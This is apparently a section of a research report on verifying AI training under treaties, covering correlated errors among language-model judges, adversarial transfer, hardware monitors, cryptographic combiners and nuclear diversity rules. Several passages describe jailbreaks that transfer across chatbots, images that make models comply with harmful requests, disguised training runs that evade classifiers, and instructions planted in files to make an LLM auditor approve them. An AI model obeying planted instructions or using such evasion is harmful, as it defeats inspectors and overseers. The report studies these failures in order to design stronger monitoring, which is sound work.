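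Language models could check code and logs that an inspected state will not show to foreigners. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a design in which a language model inside a trusted execution environment reads the private files and answers each of the verifier's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer gives the verifier at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80. Rowstron tested the system on 21 published research codebases. When he paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system reported the mismatch every time.

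He then compared the system's answers with those of a coding tool that had full access to the files, but both used Google's Gemini models. If the two make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Two accurate models agree on most cases because both are right. If two models each give a yes-or-no verdict on 1,000 cases and each is wrong on 50, they agree on 90% of the cases when they have no errors in common and on 100% when they have all 50 in common.

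| Overlap between the errors | Cases on which the models agree | Cases both get wrong | Agreement adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 | −0.05 |
| What independence predicts | 905 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Half of each model's errors | 950 | 25 | 0.47 |
| Complete | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |

Between the second and third rows, agreement rises by only 4.5 percentage points while joint errors become ten times as common. The last column corrects for this by dividing the excess agreement by the largest excess possible:

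adjusted agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Here the expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this formula to multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so observed agreement is the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the two models' probabilities for option o.

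### Ordinary errors in language models

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

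A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 CV-job pairs, and again found highly correlated errors.

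Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but on the second leaderboard accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues estimate that on that leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by about 13 or 14 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the first leaderboard the effects were closer, at about 7 points for a shared developer and 5 for accuracy. A treaty body that picked the best model from each of two rival countries would therefore avoid the effect of a shared developer but still be exposed to the effect of high accuracy.

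A hidden common origin may also explain why some models make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Comparing errors could therefore help inspectors find undeclared shared parts, much as researchers have used RSA keys to identify the software that generated them.

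Correlated errors also affect models that check other models' work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key, and found that each gave higher grades to models similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy. The inspectors' model may therefore approve mistakes in code that a similar model wrote.

These studies can overstate how alike the models are. Kim and colleagues' baseline treats every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen, but question writers often include one designed to look right. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any figure for excess agreement depends on the assumed baseline and on the models and questions the researchers chose. The answer key can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question for which the official answer was B and all four models tested answered D.

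### Newer models and larger panels

The errors of three 2026 models were even more strongly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the results for frontier models on this test.

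Statisticians often express such a correlation as an effective number of judges, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, calculated this number for larger panels.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
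| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number describes how precisely a panel estimates an average, not how often every judge is wrong at once, which is what matters for a layered system. In the panel of nine, all the judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 cases, when independence predicted less than one. Using all nine as successive checks would still have let about 5% of cases through.

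Voting has had mixed results. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

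Changing providers helped little in Hossain and colleagues' study. Errors of frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. These averages imply that two frontier models would both be wrong on roughly 5.3% of cases, and a frontier model and a small one on roughly 4.8%, even though the small models were wrong a third of the time. The small model is a useful second check because it makes different errors, but it would also raise a great many false alarms, so the gain might not be worth the inspectors' time.

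A different kind of automated judge may still make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of judging model and found that their errors were also correlated. People's errors may be more varied. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

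Those tests covered exam questions, preferences and forecasts, which are quite different from auditing code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested a closer task, in which five models judged whether programs met their requirements. The same four types of supposed error, such as logic errors and requirements that the specification did not contain, dominated every model's explanations. This is weaker evidence than a count of the programs that several models misjudged, because models can give the same type of reason about different programs.

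### Inputs crafted to fool several models

The errors in those studies were accidental, but a state hiding a training run would try to cause errors. It could use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Inputs made to fool one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. A state could therefore develop a disguise against its own classifier and then use it against an inspector's classifier that it has never seen.

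*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported that some images of handwritten digits altered to fool one network also fooled networks with a different structure or networks trained on a separate half of the data. Fewer than one in ten images fooled the separately trained networks at first, but stronger alterations raised the rate to roughly a quarter or more.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the test to five kinds of model. About 79% of the images crafted against a neural network also fooled a decision tree, but fewer than 1% of those crafted against the tree fooled the network. The protection that a second kind of model adds can therefore depend on which model the attacker studies. Images crafted on a substitute model also fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google about 96% and 89% of the time.

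There are two leading explanations, which may both be true. One is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories, so a change that pushes an input across one model's boundary tends to push it across the other's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis et al., 2019) found support for this in digit recognition, face recognition and malware detection. Attacks were more likely to transfer when the two models were sensitive to the same small changes, and when the target model reacted strongly to small changes in general. Attacks built on simpler substitute models often transferred better than those built on complex ones.

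The other explanation, which Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, is that training images contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the right label. Anyone who alters these patterns can fool a model that has learned them. To test this, they altered images to fool one network, labelled each image with that network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the results. Every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary images far better than chance. If this explanation is right, two vendors who train different kinds of model on the same recordings may give them the same weaknesses.

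### Ensembles trained to be diverse

An ensemble combines several models' answers, and researchers have tried to train ensembles whose members cannot all be fooled by the same input. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang and colleagues (2019) rewarded the members for differing in their second-choice predictions, and the ensemble did well in the original tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences, including this one and two others that combined several models, and defeated them all with attacks adapted to each. A longer and better-tuned search for inputs that fooled Pang and colleagues' ensemble removed most of its apparent protection.

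A method called DVERGE (2020) trained each member of an ensemble to resist the patterns that fooled the others. This reduced how often attacks transferred from one member to another, and it protected the ensemble fairly well against images crafted on outside models. An attacker with full access to the ensemble could still do much more damage by searching for an input that fooled all the members together.

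A 2024 defence that combined predictions from several layers of one network, at several image resolutions, had a similar history. Its developers reported strong results, but Zhang and colleagues (2024) then removed most of its robustness with standard adaptive methods. Tests using attacks that aren't adapted to a defence are therefore weak evidence of how it would hold up against a government. A treaty body should ask for results from attackers who knew the whole ensemble and had an incentive to break it.

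### Transfer between recent language and image models

Attacks developed on one language model vary widely in how often they work on others. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open models to craft text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. It worked nearly 90% of the time against GPT-3.5 but only about 2% against Claude 2. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 33 such attacks on 20 open models. An attack that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if the two represented harmless text in similar ways. This fits the evidence that similar models make similar ordinary errors.

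Studies of models that read both images and text appear to conflict. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) crafted images to make such models comply with harmful requests. Across more than 40 models, the images rarely worked on models that had not been used to craft them, except for close relatives of those that had. But in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), slightly altered images made GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 describe the wrong content in over 90% of attempts. The attackers' goals differed, so low transfer on one task does not show that two models are safe on another.

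Gupta and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on the input can transfer between models, while attacks that work through a model's internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations align. Attacks on an auditor that reads source code fall into the first group, since every model reads the same text.

Rowstron acknowledges that an inspected party could plant instructions in its files to make the auditor approve them, and that no filter could keep such text out without weakening the audit. His system instead fixes a cryptographic record of every file before the audit starts and signs everything the auditor reads, which may expose the cheating later. A second auditor from another vendor would read the same planted text, and it is very uncertain from the studies above how often the text would fool both.

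### How much carries over to chip monitoring

Most evidence on transfer comes from images and text, where an attacker can change almost any pixel or word. Disguising a training run is harder, because the chip still has to do the training. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as inference, so an operator can spread out the energy use but cannot remove it. Transfer rates measured on image models should therefore not be applied to chip monitoring without adjustment.

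The chip studies contain one rough measure of transfer. Rahman and Tajdari gave an evader full knowledge of one version of their classifier, and its disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. They then trained a new version on other disguises. It missed 13% of one family of these attacks and 57% of another when that family was not in its training data. It caught all the disguises it had been trained on.

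Rahman and Tajdari also compared four kinds of classifier. The random forest was wrong 1.79% of the time, and the runner-up, another method based on decision trees, was wrong 1.86% of the time. Both would be wrong on about 0.03% of recordings if their errors were independent, and on 1.79% if the errors overlapped completely. Rahman and Tajdari do not report which figure is closer to the actual rate.

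Training data can matter more than the kind of model. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two random forests that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, using his own recordings from the same type of chip. One had been trained only on ordinary workloads, and the other had also been trained on disguised training workloads.

| Recording | Forest trained on ordinary workloads | Forest also trained on disguises |
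|---|---|---|
| Hidden training, in the hardest case | Flagged 0% | Detected |
| Permitted work: a model reading users' prompts | Flagged 2.4% | Flagged 100% |

The two forests made opposite errors, but this diversity would not help inspectors. If they required both forests to agree, they would miss the hidden training, and if they accepted an alarm from either one, they would get a false alarm whenever a model read prompts. Kimpson's equipment sampled the current differently, which may account for some of the errors.

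Kimpson's own method instead learns only what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of hidden training. In one test, it flagged almost all of a disguised run, while Kimpson's separate training classifier caught only 76%. But it also raised alarms almost continuously on harmless non-AI work that the classifier did not flag at all.

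The new method depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed the hidden training run that was hardest to detect and gave no sign that anything was wrong. If two vendors set their monitors with the same corrupted recordings, both monitors could miss hidden training, however different their software. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

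### Would different signals help?

A model trained on power-sensor data and one trained on network-tap data are plausibly less likely to share mistakes, because their training data differ. This follows from the explanation that transfer results from patterns in the data. But two signals can have a common cause. For example, a chip's self-reported readings include its power draw, and an outside probe measures nearly the same thing.

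The chip studies also give a reason for caution. The disguise that was hardest to detect from the chip's own readings was closely related to the one that was hardest to detect with the outside probe. Both mix inference with LoRA, a light form of training that updates only a small number of parameters. When the classifiers had not seen this kind of disguise before, the one using chip readings missed it 57% of the time and the one using the probe missed it 12% to 52% of the time. Even if their misses were otherwise independent, both would miss it in about 7% to 30% of cases. Multiplying the classifiers' average miss rates over all the disguises each faced gives only 0.2% to 1%, about a thirtieth as much. The studies used different models and hardware, so these joint rates are illustrative, not measured.

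Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when a model's parameters update. With this rule, the probe caught at least 98% of these runs, which would reduce the joint miss rate to about 1% until someone found a way to hide the dip. Sensors further from the chip may depend on a similar signal. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter on a data centre's power supply detected the regular rhythm of training, but other work with a similar rhythm also triggered it. A training method without that rhythm might evade several kinds of power sensor at once.

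Signals that capture a different consequence of cheating look more promising. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer while a smart plug measured its total power. Some disguises made the main processor work hard to keep the AI chip's readings looking normal. The rest of the computer then drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work, and only the plug could detect this. Training spread over several chips was also easier to recognise, because the chips must exchange data in particular patterns. Scher and Thiergart caution that nobody yet knows how much a given workload's activity patterns vary.

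These results show that a second signal can reveal what the first misses, but not how often both fail. Measuring that would take fairly ordinary work. Rahman and Tajdari already have 13,571 pairs of chip and wall readings taken almost simultaneously. Researchers could make similar recordings of power and network traffic, train a separate classifier on each, and have one team look for disguises that defeat both.

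## Combining cryptographic schemes so that one may fail

Measurement is the only way to find out how often two monitoring devices fail together. Cryptographers can sometimes avoid measuring joint failures by combining two schemes so that the result is provably secure as long as either scheme is. The proof holds whether or not the schemes' weaknesses are related.

A robust combiner is a construction that combines several cryptographic schemes and stays secure even if some of them fail. Herzberg (2002), in *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners*, calls a combined design robust for a security property if it has that property whenever enough of its components do. Harnik, Kilian and colleagues (2005), in *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives*, define a (k, n)-robust combiner, which takes n candidate schemes for a task and performs it securely if at least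 k of them are secure. A (1, 2) combiner stays secure if one of its two schemes fails, and a (2, 3) combiner stays secure if any one of its three fails.

In the simplest example, two parties agree on a secret key by running two key-agreement schemes, which give them keys K₁ and K₂. They then use the exclusive-or of these keys, K₁ ⊕ K₂, which has a 1 wherever the bits of K₁ and K₂ differ and a 0 wherever they match. Suppose an attacker knows K₂, but K₁ still looks random. Each possible K₁ gives a different result, so the combined key looks random too. Cryptographers prove this by showing that anyone who could attack the combined key could use the same method to attack K₁.

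This proof limits the risk of failure but does not make the two schemes' failures independent. The combination is no more likely to fail than the safer of the two schemes, and the same is true of stacked verification layers when an alarm from any one layer is enough. But cryptographers can also prove that combining the schemes gives an attacker no new way to break them, and nobody can prove the equivalent for a building full of sensors.

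### Hybrid key exchange

The best-known combiners protect internet connections against future quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break X25519, a key-exchange method common in browsers, so somebody could record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. "Post-quantum" schemes are meant to resist quantum computers, but most are fairly new. CFRG (2025), a research group that advises the internet's standards bodies on cryptography, cites the worry that someone will break them as a reason to pair each with a traditional scheme.

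The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how to build such a hybrid in its guidance *Recommendations for KEMs* (2025). A KEM, or key-encapsulation mechanism, lets one party use another's public key to establish a random secret that both share. With two KEMs, the exchange goes as follows.

1. Alice generates a public and a private key for each scheme. She sends Bob the public keys, ek₁ and ek₂.
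2. Bob uses each public key to produce a random secret and a ciphertext that carries it. He keeps the secrets, K₁ and K₂, and sends Alice the ciphertexts, c₁ and c₂.
3. Alice recovers K₁ and K₂ with her private keys.
4. Both of them compute K = H(K₁, K₂, c₁, c₂, ek₁, ek₂, label) and encrypt their messages with K. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short, random-looking string, and the label identifies the schemes and settings in use.

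NIST warns that hashing only K₁ and K₂ does not always protect against active attackers, who can send Alice altered ciphertexts and learn from her responses. Suppose the second scheme is so weak that an attacker can turn c₂ into a different ciphertext that carries the same secret. Alice treats the altered pair as a new message but derives the same K as before. If the attacker can get her to reveal the keys of new messages, they learn the original key without breaking the first scheme. Hashing the ciphertexts as well prevents this, because an altered ciphertext then produces a different K.

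Encrypting a message twice in succession has a similar weakness. Herzberg showed that double encryption is robust against eavesdroppers and some active attackers, but not against the strongest standard kind of attacker. Combining two schemes in an obvious way can therefore provide less security than the better scheme alone.

### SIKE

In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested hybrids on real connections. According to ImperialViolet (2019), a Google engineer's blog, 30% of installations of two test versions of Chrome were randomly assigned a hybrid that paired X25519 with SIKE, a post-quantum scheme. Another 30% used a hybrid with HRSS, a different post-quantum scheme. Cloudflare, which ran the servers, explains that SIKE needed much more computation but had keys of only about 330 bytes, compared with about 1,100 for HRSS. Because both schemes were experimental, Cloudflare relied on X25519 to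 keep the connections safe from ordinary computers.

SIKE reached the fourth round of NIST's competition for post-quantum standards on July 5, 2022. Later that month, Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, showed how to compute its private keys. On a single processor core, their program broke the version that Chrome had tested in about 62 minutes and the largest version in less than 21 hours. Jao (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, accepted the result as legitimate within days. He and Luca De Feo had proposed the method underlying SIKE in 2011, and it went unbroken for 11 years even though the attack relies on a theorem published in 1997.

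Anyone who had recorded the 2019 connections could now work out the SIKE half of each key in about an hour. That would have been enough to read all the traffic if Chrome had used SIKE alone, but they still could not read it without the X25519 half.

But the hybrid lost the protection against quantum computers that SIKE was meant to add. Anyone who kept the recordings and later gets a large enough quantum computer will be able to read them, because only X25519 still protects them.

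The choice of the second scheme also mattered. Castryck and Decru note that their attack extends to B-SIDH, a relative of SIKE. A hybrid of SIKE and B-SIDH would have met the definition of a combiner, but the same attack would have broken both schemes. Similarly, a hybrid of X25519 and RSA would be secure if either scheme were, but a large quantum computer could break both with the same algorithm.

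### Whether hybrids are worth their complexity

NIST permits hybrids but does not require them, and its announcement offers the guidance to organizations that use them during the transition. The rules for its main type of combiner require only one of the shared secrets to come from a NIST-approved method. The United States and a rival state could therefore combine an American standard with a scheme that only the rival trusts and still comply.

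NIST also warns that the extra complexity can introduce vulnerabilities. One danger is a downgrade attack, in which someone interferes while two computers are selecting which schemes to use and causes them to use a weak one.

Other national agencies have disagreed about whether this complexity is worthwhile. The US National Security Agency has expressed confidence in the new algorithms and does not require hybrids for national security systems. Germany's BSI has recommended using post-quantum key agreement only together with a traditional scheme, and France's ANSSI expected hybrids to become optional only after about 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre accepts hybrids as an interim measure, but points out that users will have to migrate again when they drop the traditional scheme.

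They differ mainly over whether a break in a new algorithm, or in the new code that implements it, is more likely in the next decade than a serious engineering mistake in joining two schemes. The break of SIKE supports the German and French position, though less strongly than it first appears to, because SIKE was a candidate and not a standard, and cryptographers had studied its mathematics less than the lattice problems behind ML-KEM, the scheme NIST chose. For treaty equipment that nobody can easily replace, a hybrid still seems the better choice, because if the equipment relied on a single algorithm, a break in it could end the monitoring.

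### Committing to a record

A combiner that protects one property can weaken another. Commitments are the clearest example. Suppose an inspected state has to fix its list of training jobs before inspectors choose which ones to check. It publishes a commitment to the list and reveals the list later. The commitment has to be binding, so that the state cannot reveal a different list, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the list early.

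If the parties do not fully trust any single scheme, they can combine several. The choice of method decides what has to hold.

| Method | Binding if | Hiding if |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the same message under two schemes | Either scheme binds | Both schemes hide |
| Split the message by exclusive-or and commit to each part under a different scheme | Both schemes bind | Either scheme hides |
| Split the message into three shares and commit to each under a different scheme | Any two of the three bind | Any two of the three hide |

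If a state commits to the same list under two schemes, it has to break both to change the list later, because it must open both commitments to the same false list. But someone trying to read the list in secret needs to break only one scheme, because each commitment contains the whole list.

In the exclusive-or method, the state picks a random string r, commits to r under one scheme, and commits to m ⊕ r under the other, where m is the message. If m is 1011 and r is 0110, then m ⊕ r is 1101. Either string alone is random, so anyone trying to learn m has to defeat both schemes. But the state can change the message after committing by defeating only one scheme. For example, if it reopens r as 0111, the message becomes 0111 ⊕ 1101, or 1010, and the other commitment stays the same.

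The three-share method uses secret sharing, which splits a message into shares so that any two reveal it and one alone reveals nothing. Suppose the message is 7. The state picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are 10, 2 and 5. The state commits to each share under a different scheme and later opens all three.

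If one scheme leaks its share, the message could still be any number from 0 to 10, because each corresponds to a different slope. If one scheme fails to bind, the state could try to change its share, such as the 10 at x = 1. But only one line passes through the other two shares, 2 and 5, and it gives 10 at x = 1, so the verifier would reject any other value. The method works even if one scheme leaks and a different one fails to bind. A real system would use a prime far larger than 11.

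This approach also requires a third scheme that fails separately from the other two, and a rule for what happens if a commitment won't open. If the verifier accepts two shares whenever the third is missing, a state could withhold the share that would expose it. But if the verifier insists on all three, a fault in one program could make an honest state appear to be cheating.

Herzberg also built practical combiners for commitments by joining simpler ones, and Harnik and colleagues credit him with a very efficient one that works when two of three schemes are secure. When only one of two schemes of the usual kind is secure, the only method they know for combining them is indirect and very inefficient. They add that combining schemes becomes easy if security is certain for one of the two parties. For example, some commitment schemes hide the message however much computing power an attacker has,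 so the parties could combine two of those and only have to ensure binding.

### How much a second hash function adds

Many commitments depend on hash functions, and rival states might each trust only their own, such as SHA-256 for the United States and SM3 for China. Northeastern University's *Random Oracle Combiners* describes the general problem of two parties who each trust a different hash function. Publishing both hashes of a record side by side solves this, because a state can substitute a different record only if the two records collide, meaning they have the same hash, under both functions.

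In 2004, Antoine Joux showed that finding a collision for the two hashes together takes far fewer attempts than would be expected from their combined length of 512 bits, if the hash functions process a message block by block, as SHA-256 does. The best general method of finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a 256-bit hash and would take about 2²⁵⁶ for a 512-bit one.

The attacker first finds two opening blocks that bring the first hash function to the same internal state, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Starting from that state, the attacker finds another such pair, and continues until there are 128 pairs. Choosing one block from each pair gives 2¹²⁸ different messages, all with the same first hash. Two of these messages will probably also have the same second hash. The total work is roughly 128 × 2¹²⁸, or 2¹³⁵.

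A second hash function therefore makes the attack about 128 times as hard, rather than the 2¹²⁸ times one would expect from the output length. Harnik and colleagues point out that the pair is guaranteed to be as secure as whichever function survives, but may be hardly any stronger than one function if both are sound. Similarly, the effort an opponent needs to defeat separate verification layers tends to add up rather than multiply.

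Both functions in a combination can also fail. An older version of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, combined the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 in the hope that at least one would stay secure. Researchers have since found collisions for both. MD5 and SHA-1 derive from the same earlier function, and the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang led important attacks on each. SHA-256 and SM3 also resemble each other in structure, so a new technique that defeated one might be worth trying on the other.

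### When each side trusts only its own scheme

Two schemes may not be enough if each protects a different party. Harnik and colleagues found this for oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of a sender's two secrets. The sender must not learn which secret the receiver chose, and the receiver must learn nothing about the other. Cryptographers can use oblivious transfer to build almost any joint calculation on private data, such as one that lets two states check a fact about their records without showing each other the records.

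An oblivious transfer protocol that protects only one party is easy to build. The receiver can openly ask for one secret and get it, which protects only the sender, or the sender can reveal both secrets, which protects only the receiver. A combiner that could turn any two such protocols into one that protected both parties would create oblivious transfer without relying on any hard mathematical problem, which is impossible.

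Harnik and colleagues use this idea to prove that no combiner works for two candidates if it only runs them openly between the parties. They leave open whether another kind of combiner could. Meier, Przydatek and Wullschleger later proved impossibility results that also cover other kinds, though for a more demanding goal. For three candidates, of which two are secure, Harnik and colleagues give a construction that runs the candidates only six times. *OT-Combiners via Secure Computation*, by Harnik, Ishai and colleagues, generalizes this to more candidates, of which a limited number are insecure.

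The result is about protocols, but rival states could easily face the same problem with meters. If each state builds a meter that only it trusts, combining the two does not automatically produce a system that both can trust. Adding a third meter helps only if at most one of the three is bad and both states believe this.

### Two proofs about one training run

A state could also prove facts about a training run mathematically, using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could prove that the model matching a given commitment came from running an agreed program on committed data, using fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The proof system is sound if nobody can prove a false statement.

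If the verifier requires proofs from two systems, a state must defeat both to prove a false statement, so the combination is sound if either system is. But the state uses its secret data and model to make each proof, so a flaw in either system could reveal those secrets, just as an extra monitoring device adds a chance of leaks. An honest state also cannot show that it complied if either program fails to complete a proof.

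A scheme that accepts any two of three proofs would let an honest state continue when one program breaks down, and would stay sound if one proof system were bad. But it would not give the balanced protection of the three-share commitment, because a state that uses all three systems still exposes the whole secret to each one.

The parties could protect secrecy instead by nesting the proofs. The state makes a proof in one system, keeps it private, and uses the other system to prove that it has a valid proof from the first. If the outer system leaks, it reveals only the inner proof, which still hides the data, and if the inner system leaks, the outer one conceals it. Secrecy needs only one of the systems to work, but soundness needs both, because a fault in either could let a false statement through. An inspected state would probably prefer nesting, while its rival would prefer two separate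 proofs.

All this is still far from practical for large models. Kaizen, a 2024 proof system for training, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a network with 10 million parameters. Leading models have at least thousands of times as many parameters and train for many more steps.

### What the proofs leave out

A proof that a combiner is robust covers the schemes as mathematicians define them, but not the statement that the parties decide to prove. If that statement has a loophole, two sound proof systems will both prove that the state complied, even if it did not.

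Both systems may also depend on the same compiler, the program that translates the training code into a form they can handle. If the compiler drops an instruction, both systems can correctly prove that the state ran the compiled program, even though that program no longer matches the training code.

Combined schemes usually need random numbers too, and a flaw in a shared source can defeat them all. From 2006 to 2008, a faulty change to OpenSSL in the Debian operating system left so little randomness that each type of computer could generate only about 32,768 different keys of a given kind and size. The fault affected both RSA and DSA keys, so two signatures based on different mathematics would have been equally easy to forge.

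Heartbleed, another bug in OpenSSL, let attackers read a server's memory until developers fixed it in 2014. If a server had kept both halves of a hybrid key in that memory, an attacker could have read both without breaking either scheme. Running the two schemes on separate machines would reduce this risk, but some component would still have to combine the keys.

Teams that write their code separately can also make the same mistake. In 2022, the security company Trail of Bits reported that several implementations of different proof systems were unsound because of the same error. Each replaced the verifier's random questions with hash values so that the prover could work alone, but left some public values out of the hash. This let a dishonest prover forge proofs. The published paper for one of the proof systems contained the error, so programmers who followed it carefully would have reproduced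 it.

### Blockchains that require several proofs

The blockchain Taiko has used a multi-proof system. Taiko processes transactions in batches and posts the results to Ethereum, where a contract checks them. Under rules it introduced in 2025, each batch needed two proofs, chosen from four types. Two types were statements signed inside Intel's SGX trusted execution environment, one by a program based on the Ethereum client Geth and the other by one based on Reth. The other two types were mathematical proofs from the systems SP1 and RISC Zero. One of each batch's two proofs had to be the SGX proof based on Geth.

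Both mathematical systems turned out to have serious flaws in 2025. In January, the company behind SP1 disclosed faults that could let a dishonest prover prove false statements, and in June RISC Zero disclosed a soundness flaw. A blockchain that relied on a single proof from an affected version could have accepted a false result. Under Taiko's rules, an attacker would also have had to forge the SGX proof.

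But Taiko also accepted two SGX proofs, which both relied on Intel's hardware. After the TEE.fail attack, somebody with physical access to a suitable processor might have been able to forge both. The second SGX program, SP1 and RISC Zero also shared code derived from Reth, so a mistake in Reth could have produced the same wrong result in three of the four proof types. This may be why the rules made the Geth proof compulsory.

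All four types also relied on the contract that checks and counts the proofs. An attacker who found a fault in that contract, or gained the power to replace it, would not need to forge any proofs.

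## How nuclear regulators judge diversity

Nuclear regulators must decide whether two safety systems are different enough, usually without records of how often the systems fail together. A treaty body would face the same decision about its monitoring devices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published a method for deciding, which grew out of a 1979 review of one reactor design.

A reactor's protection system compares measurements such as pressure and neutron flux with set limits, and shuts the reactor down if a measurement passes its limit. Plants have several copies of the system, often four, so that one broken part cannot disable the protection. With analogue equipment, engineers could usually assume that anything affecting all the copies would act slowly, as corrosion does. As Wyman and Johnson note in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, hardware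 failures with a common cause are also often spread out over time. This gives staff a chance to find the first failure before the other copies fail.

If all four copies run identical software, one fault can disable them all at once, without that warning. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) pointed out that installing digital parts in an older plant might invalidate the assumptions about independence in its licence. Engineers would then have to redo the safety evaluation.

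### Assuming that identical parts fail together

The NRC's basic guidance is *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994, NUREG/CR-6303). Under this method, an analyst assumes that a joint failure has happened and works out what protection remains, rather than estimating the probability of the failure.

1. The analyst divides the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures will not spread to other equipment, such as a single computer.
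2. The analyst decides which blocks count as identical. Two blocks do so unless the chance of a common failure is acceptably low.
3. For each set of identical blocks, the analyst supposes that all of them fail at the same time and produce the most harmful outputs that are credible.
4. For every event in the plant's safety analysis, the remaining equipment or the operators must still keep any release of radiation within limits. For mishaps that engineers expect during a plant's life, the limit is a tenth of the one for serious accidents.

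Preckshot says that engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of blocks that count as identical. Deciding whether two blocks differ enough not to count as identical is difficult. For this, he gives six attributes and ranks the possible differences within each by how much they help.

| Attribute | A strong difference | A weak difference |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue and digital technology | The same technology with its components arranged differently |
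| Equipment | Two manufacturers with fundamentally different designs | Two versions of one design |
| Functional | Stopping the nuclear reaction with control rods or with boron | Two systems that respond at different speeds |
| Human | Two companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Pressure and neutron flux, sensed by different physical effects | A second set of similar water-level sensors |
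| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

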